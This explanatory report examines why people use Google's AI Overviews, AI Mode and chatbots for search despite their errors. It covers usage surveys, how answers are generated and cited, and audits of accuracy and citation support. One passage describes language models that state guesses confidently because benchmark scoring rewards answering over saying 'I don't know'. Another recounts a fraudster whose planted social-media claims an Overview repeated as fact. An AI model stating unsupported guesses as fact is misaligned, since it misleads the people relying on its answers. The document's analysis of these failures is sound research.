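# Why people use AI chatbots and AI summaries for search despite their errors

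## What AI search answers are and how many people use them

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a request for information. A language model is a program that produces text using patterns it has learned from very large amounts of other text. The answer may appear on a search engine's results page or in a chatbot. Until a few years ago, people who typed a question into a search engine got a page of links to follow, perhaps with a box of facts beside them. Now they often get a written answer. These answers contain errors, some of them well publicised, but the number of people who use them has kept rising.

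### From a list of links to a written answer

A traditional search engine decides which links to show and in what order, but readers choose which to open, based on each link's title, address and a line or two of text. Someone looking up a medicine, for example, can skip a shop's website and open a hospital's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which Google picked what to put forward, and users picked what to read and whom to believe.

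An AI Overview is a summary that a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes from web pages. Google places it above the ordinary results, with links to the pages it cites. Readers can still compare the ordinary results themselves, but Google has already done much of that work for them. Overviews also draw on sites beyond those results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query.

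Google decides for each query whether to show an AI Overview, without the user asking for one. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Overviews are a core feature of the search engine, like the knowledge panels that give basic facts about a person or place, and users cannot turn them off. Users can select a "Web" filter to see only links, but they must run the search first.

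Whether Google shows an Overview depends heavily on how people phrase the query. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026, each from a browser with no history, and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others. The 13.7% is a poor guide to Google searches in general, because trending queries are about the day's news and all the searches came from one location in the United States. The gap between questions and other queries is more informative, and Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more Overviews because of it.

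AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface. Users type a question into a chat box, get a written answer instead of a page of ranked links, and can ask follow-up questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Microsoft's Copilot are separate from the search results page. Many can search the web while composing a reply and cite pages they found. They can also reply without searching, using what the model learned in training, in which case there may be no source for the reader to open. People use chatbots for many things besides looking up facts, so it is hard to say how much of their use counts as search.

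The difference between an Overview and a chatbot that matters most for why people rely on them is that people choose to go to a chatbot. Xu and colleagues stress this contrast and suggest that many people who read an Overview may not realise that a machine wrote it. They did not survey readers, but polling by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, gives the suggestion some indirect support. When Pew asked US adults in February 2026 whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 10% were not sure. When it asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 3% named search engines.

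The distinction between AI Overviews, which appear unasked, and AI Mode, which people choose to use, has become less clear during 2026. In May, 9to5Google reported, Google began a worldwide change that takes people from an Overview into AI Mode when they tap "Show more" on the results page, so someone who only wanted the rest of the summary can end up in a conversation. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026), an analysis for the search-marketing trade, describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as turning into one product. A person using Google in late 2026 may not notice the differences between them, but they still matter for reading the research because most experiments and surveys treat the forms separately.

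### How many people use them

Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Sixty percent said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and 30% said they did not. Forty-nine percent said they use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults do so daily.

Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots that Pew asked about. Eighty-six percent of chatbot users do this, which is 42% of all US adults. Fewer adults use chatbots for similar purposes, such as getting medical advice (20%) or news (13%).

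These figures come from questions that begin "do you ever", so someone who asked a chatbot one thing last year counts the same as someone who asks it ten things a day. They measure how many people have used AI this way, but are little help in estimating how many lookups have moved from links to written answers.

Use varies widely by age. The table compares chatbot use, from Gottfried and colleagues, with AI summary reading, from a chart of the same survey in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

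| Age | Use chatbots | Read AI search summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 38% |
| All adults | 49% | 60% |

The two columns are only six or seven points apart among adults under 50, but at least 15 points apart among those 50 and older. This would fit with Overviews reaching people who would never have looked for a chatbot, because Overviews were added to the search engine they already used. The survey cannot establish this, because Pew did not ask people how they came to read the summaries.

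Chatbot use in the United States has grown quickly. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot, compared with 49% in February 2026 who said they use one. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use". The older wording also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave it up, so if anything the change makes the growth look smaller. The share for ChatGPT alone rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026, with a similar change of wording before the last figure.

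The only worldwide counts come from the companies themselves, and Google's are the largest. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Pichai's May 2026 figures of over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. Google had reported more than 2 billion for Overviews the previous year. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) adds that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that the Gemini app, which Google counts separately, had 950 million monthly users in July. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the app had passed 1 billion by the end of October, a gain of 350 million in a year.

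OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. CTV News puts the figure at 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the latest number, 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. That figure covers OpenAI's users collectively, including people who came to write code or draft an email. OpenAI also said earlier in 2026 that search usage in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, but the number of searches can't be calculated from that growth rate alone.

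These figures cannot be added together, since the same person may well use both AI Overviews and ChatGPT. They also measure different behaviour. The 2.5 billion includes anyone whose Google search triggers an Overview, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of preference. The billion in AI Mode is better evidence that people want such answers. Google announced that figure as it rolled out the "Show more" route worldwide, so the route can explain little of the original billion, though it may well increase later counts.

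People still use traditional search. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said in October that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years, and credited the company's investment in AI. The number could rise without more people using Google or being satisfied with it, for example if Google counts each follow-up question as a search. But nothing in the reported growth suggests that AI answers, even with their errors, are driving people away from Google.

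### Trust, reliance and calibration

Using AI search answers, trusting them, and trusting them too much are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Researchers use separate words for them.

Suppose a teacher preparing a handout for a class trip wants to know what year the local museum opened. She types the question into a search engine, and the answer at the top of the page gives 1904.

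Her *trust* is what she believes, or would say if asked, about how accurate such answers are. She might think they get this sort of fact right nine times in ten. Her *reliance* is whether she acts on the answer, in this case by putting 1904 in the handout. Trust and reliance often go together, but a teacher who tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI may still copy out the year because the bus leaves in ten minutes.

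*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, as she does if she copies 1904 when the museum opened in 1907. *Underreliance* means rejecting a right answer, as she does if 1904 is correct but she uses a different year from an old leaflet. *Calibration* is how closely her trust in a source matches its accuracy. If she expects nine right answers in ten and gets nine, she is well calibrated. If she gets only six, her trust is too high.

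Someone whose trust in a source is well calibrated can still overrely on it. Suppose the teacher looks up 100 such facts from a source that she knows is right on 90 of them. She will overrely 10 times if she accepts every answer and underrely 90 times if she rejects them all, though her belief about the source is equally accurate either way. To avoid both errors, she has to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and knowing the overall rate doesn't help her do that. She has to check the answers or find some sign in them that goes with being wrong.

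Overreliance means accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong, so someone can overrely on an AI answer and still have acted reasonably. Whether accepting it was reasonable also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would have been to look further. A wrong dose of a medicine, for example, may do far more harm than a wrong year on a class handout.

### Known errors and growing use

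The errors are well known. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the factual claims in the Overviews they collected, though an unsupported claim can still be true. Common Sense Media warns parents in its guide *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026) that the answers can be inaccurate. In Pew's survey, a majority of people who do not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason. Yet 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said that they hurt it. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and read the summaries, but they are also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to have a negative effect on society. Although this view is about society rather than the accuracy of the answers, it makes it hard to attribute the growth in use to enthusiasm.

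Use of AI search answers has grown even though they are known to make mistakes. This growth does not by itself show overreliance, since a person could consult AI answers every day and check each one. There are therefore two things to explain: why people keep using a source that they know makes mistakes, and what leads them to accept an answer or look further.

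## How an AI search answer is produced and where errors enter

One AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 contained the claim that Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission around the Moon, "orbits the Moon". But a page that Google cited for the Overview showed that the spacecraft would not enter lunar orbit. It would make a flyby, looping around the Moon once and coming back.

For a query such as "what is Artemis II", Google's software has to select the query for an AI Overview, find web pages, write a summary and attach links. An error can enter at any of these steps, and readers can seldom tell which from the finished text. Google only outlines the process in its guides for users and website owners.

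### Deciding whether to show an answer

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says an Overview should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google also tries not to show Overviews for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear when up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, as with breaking news. Google's *AI features and your website* says Overviews often don't appear.

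Google does not disclose how much confidence is enough or exactly which topics it restricts. Outsiders can only send queries and observe the results, which do not fully match Google's description. On 2 April, when the Artemis II launch drew heavy search traffic, 32.1% of the queries that Xu and colleagues sent got an Overview, more than twice their 40-day average, although a launch is a current event. Not all of that day's queries were about the launch. PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising, reports that Google's advertising documentation describes the typical trigger as a query with no single right answer. Yet nearly half of the queries beginning with "who" got an Overview, and most of those presumably have a single right answer.

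This step matters for accuracy because withholding the Overview is the closest Google comes to answering "I don't know". If a query passes this step but the web has little reliable material on it, the later steps have no good sources to draw on. Google calls such a gap a data void and reports that it has limited Overviews on these searches. The early version of AI Mode that Google described in 2025 generally shows links instead when confidence is low. A standalone chatbot has no page of links to fall back on, so it has to write a reply, even if only to say that it doesn't know.

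### Finding the pages

Google's guide for website owners describes a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search engine retrieves relevant pages, and the language model uses their contents to write the response. The model also generates extra searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The Artemis query might trigger searches about the crew, the launch date and the route.

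These extra searches may help explain why Overviews cite so many sites from beyond the first page of results. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems in September 2025. On average, 27% of an Overview's source sites were missing from the top 100 ordinary results. Sources from beyond the first page are not necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues scored cited sites for credibility from 0 to 1, and those missing from the first page averaged 0.757, compared with 0.724 for those on it.

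The best source can still be unavailable to an AI Overview, even if it ranks among the ordinary results below. Google can use a page in an Overview only if the page is in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the line or two of text under a link. According to Google, the site must also be included in Search's AI features through a setting in Google's tool for website owners.

Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode searches its live index or FastSearch, which PPC Land describes as faster but with lower-quality results. Google has also changed the model behind AI Mode several times since launch, so errors that researchers documented with one model may not recur with the next, and new ones may appear.

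Some chatbots can make errors because they don't search. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that decided for each query whether to search, and for most queries it did not. It correctly answered all 249 questions about the capitals of countries and territories from memory. But for the query "ricky hatton cause of death", sent when the boxer's death was in the news, it reported that Hatton was alive.

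Searching also doesn't always help. Google's Overviews were the only one of the five AI systems to get a capital wrong, giving Atlanta, the capital of the US state of Georgia, as the capital of the country Georgia. The model that relied on memory alone did not make this mistake. Overviews may have made it because the search returned pages about the US state.

The same query can also produce different answers at different times, so one reader may see an error that another does not. This happens partly because the pages change and partly because the model's choice of words is somewhat random. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" five minutes later, the answers changed in up to 27% of cases.

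### Jokes and planted pages

A relevant, easily found page can still be nonsense. In 2024, soon after Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, one of them answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Others repeated sarcastic or mischievous forum posts, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google attributed the rocks answer to a data void, since hardly anyone had written seriously about the question. It announced more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on satire and on user-generated content that could offer misleading advice.

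In these cases the model repeated what was on the page rather than inventing it, but left out the signs that the writer was joking. Someone who found the glue advice in a forum thread could have used the rest of the thread to judge it.

People also put false material online on purpose. In 2026, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man and an alleged accomplice with defrauding women he met mostly through dating apps. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the man allegedly posed as a professional American football player and that the pair took about $1.3 million from 26 identified victims. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. Search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he played for his supposed team, because of false claims he had made on social media, according to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI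 Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). At least one AI Overview presented his supposed career as fact.

These allegations do not establish how many of the women saw an AI answer or lost money because of one. The document also mentions search engines alongside AI, so the problem is not limited to AI summaries. But a link to the man's own profile at least shows who is making the claim. When the same claim appears as a sentence in Google's summary, it can look like the independent confirmation these women were looking for.

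### Writing the summary

The model writes its summary one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation given the query, the retrieved pages and the patterns it learned in training. The retrieved pages make well-supported sentences more likely, but the model can still write things that are not in them. Google maintains that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" (produce plausible falsehoods) in the way that other language model products might, because it designed them to show only information that high-quality web results support. But Google also warns on its help page that Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

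Some mistakes come from combining facts about different things. Xu and colleagues collected an Overview stating that the 2026 Oscars ceremony was "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. ET on Sunday, March 15, 2026". The cited pages confirmed the date, but the only one with that finishing time was about the 2025 ceremony. The Overview had combined the 2026 date with the 2025 time in a sentence that read like an official schedule.

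Sources may also disagree. One Overview gave 2024 as the year of *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director. Netflix's page gave the same year, but *The Hollywood Reporter* gave 2023. A summary with one date is easier to read than one that explains the discrepancy, but the reader doesn't learn that the sources disagree.

Shortening a text can remove a qualification that the meaning depends on. If a page recommends a treatment for adults with mild symptoms, a summary might leave out "with mild symptoms" and be wrong for some readers, even though every word in it came from the page.

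The model can also add a claim from memory. An Overview about the Coachella music festival listed the company AXS as a place to buy tickets, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. They named other sellers, including the festival's own website and StubHub. The claim may well be true, and the model could have learned it in training or taken it from a retrieved page that Google did not cite.

### Attaching the citations

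Google says that while the model is generating an Overview, it identifies further supporting pages, which allows Google to display a wider set of links than in an ordinary search. Some links may therefore lead to pages that seemed to fit the text rather than pages the model used in writing it, even though they look like footnotes. Google's guides do not explain how the system matches a page to a sentence.

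A cited page may be on the right subject but not contain the claim. Overviews cite a median of eight pages, so a reader may have to open all of them to be sure that a claim has no support. Worse, the page may contradict the claim, as with Artemis II. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the summary cannot detect this.

A citation can also go out of date. Overviews about the weather take temperatures and rain forecasts from Google's live data and cite frequently updated weather sites. A reader who opens the cited page a few hours later may find a different temperature, even if the Overview was right when it appeared.

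### Five labels for comparing a claim with its sources

To find such mismatches, Xu and colleagues used a language model to split each Overview into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. The model then compared each claim with the text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels. The table defines the labels and shows what the cited pages would have to contain for the Artemis II claim to get each one, though only the "incorrect" row describes what happened.

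| Label | Definition | When "Artemis II orbits the Moon" would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page supports the claim directly and explicitly | A page describes the mission as orbiting the Moon |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader or less specific terms | A page mentions only a trip around the Moon |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | One page describes an orbit and another a flyby |
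| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | A page rules out lunar orbit and describes a loop around the Moon |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | The pages cover the crew and the rocket but not the route |

Xu and colleagues count clear and vague claims as supported and the other three kinds as unsupported. Omitted claims are the most common unsupported kind.

The labels measure how well an Overview matches its sources, not whether it is true. If Google had cited a page with the same mistake about Artemis II, the claim would have counted as clear. The answer about eating rocks would probably have counted as supported too, since it followed its source. But some weather figures were labeled "incorrect" or "omitted" only because the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it.

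"Vague" also covers some claims that could mislead people. Xu and colleagues gave that label to the Oscars finishing time, so it counts as supported, even though the time came from the previous year's ceremony.

It is also hard to tell from a label where an error entered. In the Artemis II case, "orbits" could be a careless paraphrase of "loop around". It could also come from the model's training, since people often use the word loosely, or from a retrieved page that Google did not cite. The label would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ, since better sources would not help if the model had misread a good one.

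### Why the wording stays confident

Neither the claim about Artemis II nor the one about the Oscars includes a "probably." A person who had estimated the finishing time from last year's ceremony might have said it was a guess. Language models often leave this out, partly because of how developers train and test them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, begins its explanation of these errors with pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce patterns in a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a particular person's birthday, and a model that hasn't seen the date can still produce a plausible one. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different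 wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that generating true statements is, in a certain sense, at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Roughly, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements in a test where half are valid and half are errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies that the model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on an idea from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

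The estimate applies even if all the training text is true, but only in a simplified setting and to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points for answering and none for declining, so it should always answer. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and the tenth gave only partial credit.

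OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly better, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

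Searching the web reduces the problem, because a web page may contain a fact the model never learned. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to find a confident answer. This applies to AI search answers written from thin evidence.

One remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. That is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right when the penalty is 3 points, or more than 90% when it is 9.

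In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, stating the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still answered too often. At the two highest penalties, 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

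The same experiment shows why a developer who looks only at accuracy might reject an improvement. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with one point off for each error, it raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Scoring is probably not the whole explanation. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain, cites research in which training on human feedback amplified overconfident language. That could change the tone of an answer even when the facts are the same, and readers respond to tone. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards matter. When researchers trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know", moderate rewards significantly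 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

How far this applies to AI Overviews is uncertain, because Google does not publish how it scores the customised Gemini model that writes them. Google reported that, when training the model for the early version of AI Mode, it rewarded statements that were more likely to be accurate and were supported by the model's sources. This should discourage made-up statements, but it is not the same as rewarding the answer "I don't know". Google still warned that AI Mode might, in rare cases, "confidently present" inaccurate information.

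Google also says that on many questions where accuracy is especially important, such as health and money, Overviews tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. These reminders are useful, but they depend on the subject of the question and don't show how well each sentence in the answer is sourced.

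## How often the answers are wrong or unsupported

An AI search answer can fail in at least three ways, though news reports often give a single error rate. The answer may be false, the pages it cites may not support it, or those pages may be poor sources. Each problem can occur without the others.

A Google AI Overview gave the wrong year when asked when Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum. It answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. A New York Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes the three pages that Google cited. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter didn't mention the opening date, a travel blog had inexact information, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three would have had reason to doubt the answer, but could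 not have settled the date from them.

### Whether the answers are true

The Marley question comes from the best-known test of whether AI Overviews are true. The AI startup Oumi ran the test at the request of the New York Times, putting the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions, with an answer key, that OpenAI's researchers used in their work on why models guess. Oumi's software searched for each question, tried again if no Overview appeared, and took a screenshot. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the Overview with the key.

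In October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the Overviews were correct. In February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3, 91% were.

"Correct" here refers only to the fact the question asked for. An Overview that gave the right opening year for the museum but the wrong street address would still count as correct. The share of Overviews with no false statements could therefore be lower than 91%, but Oumi did not measure it.

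Some of the wrong answers came from misreading a good source. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which listed him, but the Overview said there was no record of his induction.

Google responded that the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes, so Oumi may have marked some correct Overviews wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' accuracy on the two versions differs by no more than about three percentage points. This supports the finding that about nine in ten answers were right, but three points is a large difference when the error rate is only 9%, because the true rate could be 6%.

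Google also objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for, and this objection is harder to rebut. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than average. A simple search, such as one for the capital of France, is much less likely to return a wrong answer.

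But ordinary searches also include questions that SimpleQA leaves out because their answers change. In late 2025, a Toronto data analyst saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a newspaper headline about it appeared directly below. SimpleQA can't measure how often this happens. The 9% could be too high or too low for ordinary searches, though it is probably too high for simple lookups.

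Using an AI judge is a smaller problem for this part of the test. GPT-5 can make mistakes, but deciding whether "1987" matches "1986" is easy, and Oumi checked a sample of the judgments by hand. Google's answers vary from one search to the next, so the 9% it gets wrong are not always the same questions.

Searching the web seems to make the answers much more accurate. Google's own analysis found that 28% of Gemini 3's output was incorrect without search, about three times Oumi's rate for Overviews. The comparison is rough because, according to The Decoder, Google was probably running a smaller version of Gemini 3 in Search at the time. Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary links, which also lead to inaccurate pages.

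Google has replaced the tested model at least twice. It moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May (Mousicos, 2026, *Google Search Will Now Be Completely Powered by AI*). In November, Google made a newer model the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

Nobody appears to have repeated Oumi's test on either model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% in four months, so it may have improved again, but this is a guess. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer audit, run in September 2026. That audit covers only health questions and scores answers against doctors' criteria, so its results can't be compared with the 91%.

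### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported what the Overviews stated, and the newer model did worse on this measure. The share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the sources did not fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February.

Multiplying these shares by the accuracy rates shows that about 54% of all Overviews were both correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63), and about 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's figure for February is 39%, and rounding could account for the difference.

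| Overviews in Oumi's test | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So Google gave more right answers in February, but readers could fully check fewer of them by following the links.

These figures may make the links look worse than they are, partly because an Overview counted as "fully supported" only if the sources backed every claim in it. If a page confirmed the museum's opening year but not an extra detail about the building, the answer counted as ungrounded, although a reader could easily have checked the year. The share of correct answers that readers could not verify must therefore be lower than 56%, perhaps much lower.

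Second, Oumi compared the Overviews with passages rather than whole pages. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, and Oumi left out Overviews with any other kind of link. A claim that the passage doesn't support could still be supported elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text from the page, or sources that Google did not show.

Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages instead. Their trending queries produced 7,583 Overviews, of which they could check 7,491. A language model split these into 98,020 atomic claims and assigned each claim one of the five labels described earlier. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Xu and colleagues counted all three groups as unsupported, for a total of 11.0%.

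The 11.0% figure depends on the accuracy of the language model that did the checking. Two people reviewed the 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 Overviews and found 24 faulty and none made up. But the model had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. The researchers also had two people judge 100 of the claims the model had labeled, 20 for each kind of label. The model's label matched the final human decision in 98 cases and was too lenient in the other two.

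This is a good result, but 20 labels of each kind is a small sample. The model labeled 84.6% of all claims "clear", and people found one error among the 20 "clear" labels they reviewed. If that claim should have been labeled "vague", the 11.0% rate of unsupported claims would not change, because both labels count as supported. But if one in 20 of all "clear" claims were unsupported, the rate would rise by about four percentage points.

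Other problems with the method also raise the rate of unsupported claims. For example, some weather forecasts changed before the researchers saved the cited pages. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which consists mostly of weather queries, counted as supported. This has little effect on the overall rate because the category supplied only 128 of the Overviews. If those Overviews contained an average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

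A larger problem is that Xu and colleagues could not read social media and video pages, which make up about 14% of the links in Overviews. A claim taken from a YouTube video would count as omitted even if the video supported it. Of the 10,816 unsupported claims, 5,658 were omitted or incorrect claims in Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these, 5,158 unsupported claims would remain, or 5.3% of all claims.

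That assumption is very generous because it includes claims that another cited page contradicted. Even if a video supported one of those claims, the sources would conflict, and Xu and colleagues count such claims as unsupported. If the unread pages support only the omitted claims, the rate falls to about 6.7%. Both figures still include some of the weather claims, so neither is a strict minimum, but they suggest that the method alone cannot explain most of the 11.0%.

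### Why the audits disagree

A third of the claims in Oumi's test were unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Agnoli and colleagues found an even higher rate. The audits differed in the questions they used and in the text their checkers were given.

| Audit | Questions | Text available to the checker | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Hard factual questions | The passages that the links point to | 67% |
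| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | All cited pages, except social media and video | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Pages cited for that particular statement | 47%, or about 57% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues count a statement as supported only if the pages cited for that statement back it up. In their audit, Xu and colleagues accept support from any page cited in the Overview. Their looser rule is better for checking whether the information is somewhere in the sources. The stricter rule is better for checking whether each citation is in the right place, which is what matters to a reader who clicks on one link.

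The checkers also differ. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a public model from Oumi that judges whether a text supports a claim. Its verdicts matched those of human coders in 81 of the 100 cases compared. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the person thought the page supported the statement, but HallOumi marked it as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues therefore corrected their raw figure of 47.1% to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%.

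Oumi used HallOumi++, a newer, unreleased version. In a hand check of 25 accurate Overviews, Oumi found only one kind of mistake, at a rate of about 3%. But 25 is a small sample, and Oumi sells tools for building such models, so an independent check would be useful. If HallOumi++ shares some of the older version's strictness, the true share of supported claims in Oumi's test was higher than 67%.

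Question difficulty probably matters too, but perhaps less. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their rate of unsupported claims is higher partly because their questions were more complex than trending searches. But in their data, support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, a small drop compared with the gap between the audits. Health claims also did not fare especially badly in the other audit, where 94.8% were supported. The checker and the text it was allowed to use probably account for much of the disagreement.

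For everyday searches, the 11.0% is probably the better guide because it comes from things people were looking up. The sample is skewed, though, with more than half of the Overviews about sports or entertainment. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a paper on citation failures, cites an earlier audit of generative search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers. The total includes sentences that had no citation. That audit covered other products, so the difference doesn't show that Google has improved.

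### From single claims to whole answers

An error rate of 11% per claim sounds low, but people read answers, and an answer contains many claims. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had about 13 each. If every claim has an 89% chance of being supported, and one claim's support has nothing to do with another's, the chance that all 13 are supported is 0.89 multiplied by itself 13 times:

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

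Only about 22% of Overviews would then be fully supported. Even at the generous 5.3% rate, the same calculation gives only 49%.

The actual share of Overviews with no unsupported claims was 41.9%, nearly twice the estimate. This is partly because Overviews vary in length, and a short one has fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. It is also because unsupported claims tend to occur together in the same Overviews. If every Overview had 13 claims and the unsupported ones were scattered at random, only one or two of the 7,491 Overviews would have support for fewer than half of their claims. Xu and colleagues found 205 such Overviews, including 64 in which no claim had support.

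Wrong or unsupported details may cluster in the same answers because the search went wrong. If Google finds pages about the wrong year's ceremony, for instance, several details in the answer may be wrong. The method also causes some of the clustering, since a weather page that has changed can make every temperature in an Overview look unsupported.

Because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, more answers are free of them than the 11% would suggest. But a reader who finds one unsupported claim has more reason to be suspicious of the rest. Overviews with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 on average. The median Overview had 93% of its claims supported.

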